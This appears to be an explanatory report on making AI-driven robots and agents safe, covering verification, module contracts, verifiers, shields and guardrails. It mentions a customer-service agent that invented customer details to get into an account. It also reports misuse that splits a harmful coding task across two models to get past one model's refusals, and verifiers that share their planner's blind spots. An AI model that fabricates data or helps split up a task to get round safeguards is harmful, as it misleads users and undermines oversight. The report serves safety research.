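In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem showed how much easier it had become to produce proofs about software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude, the company's AI model, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use) and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026), the proofs run to 180 million lines.

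The libraries already had test programs for fuzzing, which means feeding software huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. Even a ten-byte file has about 10<sup>24</sup> possible contents, so fuzzing can try only a tiny fraction of them. The proofs cover every input below 64 megabytes for 239 of these test programs. They show that each program finishes normally on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

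A month earlier, Claude had written the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that it took 11 days and 13 million lines. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that even simple software proofs were a heavy burden on highly specialized experts. Their hope that AI would take over much of the work has largely come true.

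These results advance the search for proofs but do much less for the other two parts of Guaranteed Safe AI, the world model and the specification, because those are easiest to produce for software. A processor follows written instructions, so a model of it can be nearly exact, and "does not crash" is a simple rule. But a library that decodes medical scans could satisfy that rule and still show the wrong patient's scan.

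Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications, models and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but Ammann makes the same point in a thesis that directs funding to tools that help people audit specifications.

The hospital's supplier could now reasonably try to prove that the code reading the laser scanner never crashes, whatever the scanner sends. That would remove one way for the robot to hit someone, but it would not reduce the 1% chance that the model of the ward is wrong, because that chance depends mostly on what patients do.

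## Testing whether safe parts make a safe system

A supplier could prove that the scanner's code never crashes, measure the world model's errors, add a verifier, and still deliver a robot that runs into patients. Each result holds only under certain conditions, so the system also needs a way to ensure that those conditions hold on the ward.

### Assumptions and guarantees

Software engineers have used assume-guarantee reasoning since the 1980s to make those conditions explicit. They write a contract for each module, with an assumption about its inputs and surroundings and a guarantee of how it will behave if the assumption holds. The system is safe only if each assumption is guaranteed by another module or holds in the system's environment.

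Suppose the hospital robot creeps past patients at 0.3 metres per second, so that it needs only half a metre to stop in time.

| Part | Assumption | Guarantee | Chance of failure per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | The scanner is clean | It locates everyone nearby | 0.1% |
| Planner and verifier | Those locations are right | No route passes within half a metre of anyone | 0.05% |
| Brakes | The floor is dry | The robot stops in 0.3 seconds | 0.01% |

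The world model's guarantee covers the planner's assumption, but no module guarantees a dry floor. If the manufacturer tested the brakes only on dry floors and cleaners mop the ward every morning, every part can pass its tests and the robot can still slide into someone while the floor is wet.

Contracts can also depend on each other in a circle. The world model may be accurate only while the robot moves slowly, and the planner may keep the robot slow only while the world model is accurate. This circular reasoning is sound if each guarantee relies on what the other module did a moment earlier and the robot starts safe. Otherwise, both modules could go wrong together without either breaking its contract.

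Let f<sub>i</sub> be the chance that module i breaks its guarantee while its assumption holds, and let a be the chance that the world breaks an assumption. Then

P(harm) ≤ f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>n</sub> + a

If none of these failures happens, each guarantee supports the next and nobody gets hurt. Harm therefore requires at least one of them, and the chance of at least one can't exceed the sum of their chances, whether or not they are independent. The modules in the table add up to 0.16%. If the floor is wet, the scanner is dirty or a patient is running on 0.5% of rounds, the limit is 0.66%. Brakes ten times as reliable would lower it only to 0.651%. (World-model errors limit route certificates in the same way.)

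### Does an agent need three layers?

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to agents that plan with a language model. In its example, a caregiver tells a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, check that the residents are well and have had enough to drink, and not disturb anyone who is resting.

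The robot has three safety layers, and each relies on the guarantees of the one before it. The user layer compares the plan with the instructions and the home's policies before the robot observes anything. It would reject a route through a bathroom with the cameras on. The operational layer uses sensor readings to decide whether the robot may act at all in the current conditions, and it blocks the visit to room 15, where a clinical procedure is under way. The functional layer runs continuously while the robot moves. It stops the robot if a resident steps into the corridor, and it limits the force of the arm.

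For illustration, Bensalem and colleagues suppose that the layers succeed 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. The failure rates add up to 23%, so the robot is safe at least 77% of the time. If the layers fail independently, the figure is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or about 79%. It could be higher if the user layer removes plans that would have caused trouble later. The exact formula is

P(safe) = p<sub>U</sub> × p<sub>O|U</sub> × p<sub>F|OU</sub>

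where the second factor is the operational layer's success rate on plans that the user layer got right, and the third is the functional layer's success rate when both earlier layers succeeded. With 94% and 96% for these, the result is about 86%.

Another of the paper's formulas is wrong. It adds the chance of each pair of layers failing together to the 77%. The paper calls the result, 83.0%, a lower bound, but the exact value from the same inputs is 82.6%. The formula gives an upper bound because it counts a failure of all three layers as safe, so a hospital that used it would overstate its robot's safety.

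The title's claim that three layers are "structurally required" depends on three requirements that the researchers chose. The system must decide whether an action is permitted before it observes the world, judge its surroundings from sensor readings, and control movement while it happens. According to the proof, any design with fewer than three stages either breaks one of these requirements or contains all three stages in a single component. A single program that ran the three checks in turn would therefore count as three layers, which makes the claim hard to refute and much weaker than it sounds. The first requirement is also debatable, since permission to enter a room may depend on whether the patient is asleep, which the robot has to look to find out.

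Dividing the system into stages still has more modest benefits. It allows checks at more than one stage, which matters because some information arrives late, and a check that runs only before the robot sets off can't prevent a collision in the corridor. Visible boundaries between the stages also let an auditor measure each one. But Bensalem and colleagues say that engineers must repeat those measurements after replacing the language model. The same instruction can also produce different plans, and each step depends on earlier ones, so standard statistical methods don't directly apply. Nobody has yet worked out how to estimate the three factors reliably for such an agent.

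### When the planner and the verifier share a blind spot

The planner and the verifier share a row in the table of contracts because harm requires both to fail. Suppose the planner proposes an unsafe action 1% of the time and the verifier misses 5% of these. If the misses are independent from one action to the next, the chance of at least one harm in 1,000 actions is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.05)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 39%

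If a shared blind spot raises the misses to 50%, the chance is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.50)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 99%

With one proposal per round and 40 rounds a day, 1,000 actions take 25 days.

A supplier could honestly report that the verifier misses 5% of dangerous routes when it actually misses 50% of the dangerous routes the planner chooses. The supplier may have tested the verifier on dangerous routes that engineers made up, but the planner's own dangerous routes are different because each one scored well enough for the planner to choose it. If the planner and the verifier both mistake wheelchairs for furniture, the verifier will approve every route that is dangerous for that reason. If those routes make up 47% of the planner's dangerous routes and the verifier misses 5% of the rest, it misses about half overall. The same could happen without any collusion to LawZero's generator and estimator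 if they are one model, or to copies of a model that propose and criticize plans.

A difference this large is fairly easy to detect. In 2,000 simulated rounds, the planner should make about 20 unsafe proposals. A verifier with a 5% miss rate would pass about one of them, and one with a 50% miss rate would pass about ten. The simulator has to identify the unsafe proposals from the true positions of people and furniture, because the verifier's own labels would mark the ones it missed as safe.

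Overlapping errors have the opposite effect on the three layers, where a single failure is enough to make the system unsafe. If each layer's failure rate stays the same, more overlap means fewer occasions when anything fails. This reduces the true risk, although Bensalem and colleagues warn in an appendix that more overlap increases it. An engineer therefore needs to know whether harm takes one failure or several before deciding whether shared errors are a problem.

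### Signals that carry more than their label

A contract may say that a signal carries the probability that a patient is unsteady, when the signal also carries other information. Researchers have studied this problem in concept bottleneck models, which have two parts. Given a picture of a bird, for example, the first part estimates concepts that people have named, such as whether the wings are red. The second part predicts the species from those estimates alone. In principle, a person can correct the wing estimate and see how the answer changes.

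The first part usually sends probabilities, though, and these can carry information beyond the concept, a problem researchers call leakage. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, while a number from 0.00 to 1.00 can carry between six and seven. If engineers train both parts together to name species, the first part might learn to send 0.91 for red wings in a forest and 0.94 for red wings at sea, and the second part might learn to use the difference. Both numbers round to a correct "yes", so a test of the concept would not reveal the problem.

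In the hospital robot, the unsteadiness score might come to also encode the ward number, because staff on some wards move out of the way faster. If a nurse then corrected a patient's score from 0.34 to 0.10, the planner would also act as if the robot were on a different ward.

Engineers can test for leakage by taking patients who are equally steady and trying to predict their ward from the scores alone. They can also round the scores to yes or no and see whether deliveries get worse. Rounding removes most of the scores' room to carry extra information, but it also removes useful information about how uncertain the estimate is. Training the parts separately helps less than one might expect, because an accurate probability still reflects anything else in the picture that made the concept more or less likely.

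### A safety rule that holds for every message

In the system described in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026), a large model processes camera images and the instruction, then sends a short list of numbers to a small network. The small network also receives readings from simple safety sensors, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle in eleven directions, and it alone chooses the action. Corsi, Kim and Fox don't restrict what information the large model's numbers can carry, but they make sure that those numbers can't cause an unsafe action.

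The small network has two layers of 32 units, so existing tools can analyse it. The safety rule is that for every sensor reading s in a danger region and every possible message z, the network must not choose an action listed as unsafe for that region. For example, if the sensors detect a wall just ahead, the network must not choose "forward", even if the large model has misread the instruction or hallucinated an open door. The analysis assumes only that each number in the large model's message lies between −1 and 1, which a function on the model's output enforces.

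Before deployment, a program searches the combinations of readings and messages and certifies the regions where the rule holds. The certification is statistical, and the target in the main experiments was 99.99% confidence that the rule fails on at most 0.5% of the certified region. Outside those regions, a shield checks each action while the robot runs and replaces the unsafe ones.

| Simulated task | Inputs certified | Runs with a violation, no shield | Success, no shield | Success, with shield |
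|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple 2D arena | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, ready-made model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the shield on, there were no violations in any task. The shield reduced performance only slightly, except with the ready-made model, whose success rate fell by 12 percentage points even though the shield replaced only about 1% of its actions. Corsi and colleagues also tested a real robot indoors. It had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield on, compared with a collision rate of 28% with it off. It reached its goal 61% of the time either way. This is encouraging, but a robot with a true collision rate of 15% would still have about a 5% chance of having no collisions in 18 runs.

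The certified percentages are shares of all possible inputs, and the robot may spend much more of its time on uncertified inputs than these percentages suggest, for example in crowded corridors. The rule can also only cover things that the safety sensors measure. Corsi and colleagues note that it can't cover a glass too near the edge of a table, and it wouldn't stop a hospital robot from leaving medicine at the wrong bed.

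Even so, this is one of the best answers yet to the problem of replacing a module. If the small network's weights stay fixed, the hospital can change the large model and the certificate still holds. The robot may become useless, though, because the small network learned to work with the old model's messages. Engineers may then have to retrain the small network and repeat the verification, which took less than an hour for each simulated task.

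### What a verifier does to task success

A verifier that blocks unsafe actions may still leave the task undone. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) measured this in *The Verifier Tax*, using simulated customer service for an airline and an online shop. The agents had to follow written policies, such as confirming a customer's identity before changing a booking. The researchers tested two small language models, each in three designs, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 2,970 episodes.

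In the first design, the model acted directly. In the second, the same model also served as a planner and a verifier, and the verifier could reject an action up to three times before the system allowed it. The third design added the company's policy to the verifier's instructions. A success counted as safe only if the agent broke no rule while completing the task.

| Model and task | Safe success, no verifier | Unsafe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier with policy | Unsafe success, verifier with policy |
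|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% | 21.2% | 0.6% | 20.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% | 28.0% | 4.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.6% |

Sah and colleagues report that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's non-compliant actions in the retail tasks, but nearly all of the model's successes there still broke a rule. These results are hard to reconcile unless the verifier and the final audit checked for different things. The most likely difference is invented customer details, which the audit found in 93.7% of the model's retail episodes. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to share personal information, so the agent searched for "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, got into an account and completed the task. A verifier that only reads the conversation may not detect where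 an identifier came from. Sah and colleagues suggest using ordinary code to trace each identifier to an earlier database result.

The clearest drawback of verification was that agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Blocking actions did little to help agents that rarely did the task properly. Safe success was only 0–2.6% without verification, and the experiments don't show that verification reduced it. More attempts probably wouldn't have helped either, since only 28 episodes used all three and only one of those succeeded.

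Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and rated the evidence for the verifier tax "Very Low", mainly because it comes from a single narrow study. They also mention two other benchmarks with a similar pattern. In one, the best agent completed fewer than 40% of tasks while obeying every safety rule. In the other, an agent designed for safety did much better than ordinary agents. Dantas and colleagues think blocked agents look for other unsafe routes, but unsafe success was about as common without the verifier, so blocking may not be the cause.

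A verifier can make a planner both safer and more useful, especially when it explains its rejections. In *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for simulated household robots. It uses formal logic and gives a reason for each rejection, for instance that the pot is metal and the microwave is on, which could cause sparks. Without the verifier, the planner took hazardous actions in 11.9% of plans and reached 56.8% of its goals. With rejections alone, hazardous actions fell to zero and the planner reached 63.4% of its goals. With explanations, it reached 77.3%, still with no hazardous actions.

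However, the guarantee assumes that the description of the scene is correct. In the main experiment, people corrected each description by hand before the verifier used it. The system's own perception module was only 76.3% accurate. When Wu and colleagues injected some errors, such as listing an object as both plastic and metal, the system always stopped to ask a question. But a contradiction is easy to detect with logic. If the perception module overlooks a bottle of bleach, the description is still consistent, and the verifier approves the plan.

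### Separate guardrails for robots

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a robot needs several kinds of safety mechanism, all outside the model that controls it. A collision filter can't detect when handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a language model that can detect this is too slow to prevent a collision.

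Kim and colleagues' guardrail has a monitoring layer that estimates risks and an intervention layer with two gates. The decision gate can reject a plan or ask a person to clarify it, and the action gate can change or stop individual movements. The robot must not be able to bypass these gates. Kim and colleagues want the guardrail to share no weights or training objectives with the model it guards, and as little training data as possible. They also want engineers to be able to test and replace each part of the guardrail separately.

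Gates that work well alone can still combine badly. In one of the paper's examples, a robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule about hot objects and children would reject the plan, leaving the robot standing still, holding the pan. In the coordinated version, the monitor raises the action gate's minimum distance from the child from the usual 30 centimetres to a metre, and the decision gate lets the robot continue if it can keep that distance. The robot then slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

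The case for "necessary" relies on examples like this and on gaps in the alternatives. No experiment compares the approaches. The case is convincing for physical limits, which a simple, independent mechanism can enforce, but weaker for judgements about context, because the guardrail needs a large model of its own to make them. Kim and colleagues admit that models from different companies may share training data and fail together, and that nobody has a good measure of how independent two models are.

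### Safety as a property of the whole

Kim and colleagues also call safety a "system property", a view that the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson has defended for decades. Leveson argues that a component is not safe or unsafe by itself, and that accidents can happen even when every component does what its specification requires. One example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Its legs probably produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which was normal for them. The software registered the signal as a landing and shut down the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air.

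For Leveson, the system also includes operators, managers and rules. Suppose the hospital robot always stops for people. After a few months, nurses may stop looking out for it and step in front of it, so it stops constantly and the insulin arrives late. Every module still meets its contract, but the nurses' behaviour has changed. Leveson would start from the harms the hospital wants to avoid, work out what each part and person must do to prevent them, then ask how those controls could break down. This method is compatible with assume-guarantee reasoning if engineers derive the contracts from those harms and keep checking the assumptions about people.

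Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents that cannot reach a forbidden result separately can sometimes reach it together. This happens when the result requires two capabilities and each agent has a different one. Suppose one hospital module can read patient records and another can post delivery updates on a public screen. Neither module alone can publish a patient's records, but together they can.

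Spera concludes that checking components separately gives no formal guarantee about the whole. This is true of separate checks alone, but engineers can also check the combination. Spera has a provisional patent on a procedure for doing this, which lists what the modules can do, adds everything those capabilities make possible together, and repeats until nothing new appears. In a sample of 900 recorded tasks, 42.6% had a step that needed several capabilities at once, which shows that such combinations are common but not that they are dangerous. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) takes a similar approach to add-on skills for AI agents, applying the same security rule to the whole installed set as to each skill.

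People can also combine models on purpose. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) studies someone who splits a harmful task between a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a weaker model that does not. The capable model sees only harmless pieces of the work, so its safeguards never fail. When the task was to write code with a deliberate security flaw, one pair of models succeeded 43% of the time, while neither managed more than about 3% alone, so testing either model by itself would have missed most of the risk. The gap is too large to dismiss, even though the models are now old and another AI model graded the results.

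Some faults appear only with particular versions or settings, and *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points to methods that software engineers already use to find them. A robot with ten modules and three versions of each has 59,049 possible combinations. Engineers can cover every pair of versions with fewer than 20 well-chosen tests, but these could miss a fault that needs three particular versions at once.

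### Tests for an assembled system

A hospital can ask for the following tests in this order, starting with those that don't need a moving robot.

1. List every assumption in every contract, and next to it the module or person responsible for making it true. An assumption with no one responsible, such as the dry floor, is a failure even if nothing has gone wrong yet.
2. Add up the permissions of all the installed modules and apply each security rule to the total. The system fails if the modules together can do something that the rules forbid.
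3. Send the verifier and any safety module extreme, random and misleading messages while the sensors report danger. One message that gets an unsafe action through is enough to fail.
4. Try to predict unrelated facts, such as the ward number, from each signal between modules. If the predictions beat guessing among patients with the same true condition, the signal is leaking.
5. Collect the planner's own unsafe proposals from a few thousand simulated rounds and count how many the verifier passes. A miss rate well above the supplier's figure suggests a shared blind spot.
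6. Remove a patient from the world model's output while leaving them in the simulated corridor. The system fails if the robot keeps going, because its other safeguards then depend on the same mistaken output.
7. Run the same deliveries with the verifier on and off, and count safe successes, unsafe successes and unfinished tasks separately. Many blocked actions with no increase in safe successes are a sign that the planner can't find a safe alternative.
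8. Run a supervised trial on one ward and record every broken assumption, including those that hurt nobody. The safety case fails if assumptions break more often than it allows, or if staff start to behave differently around the robot in ways that it did not consider. After any change to a module, the supplier should go back to the first test.
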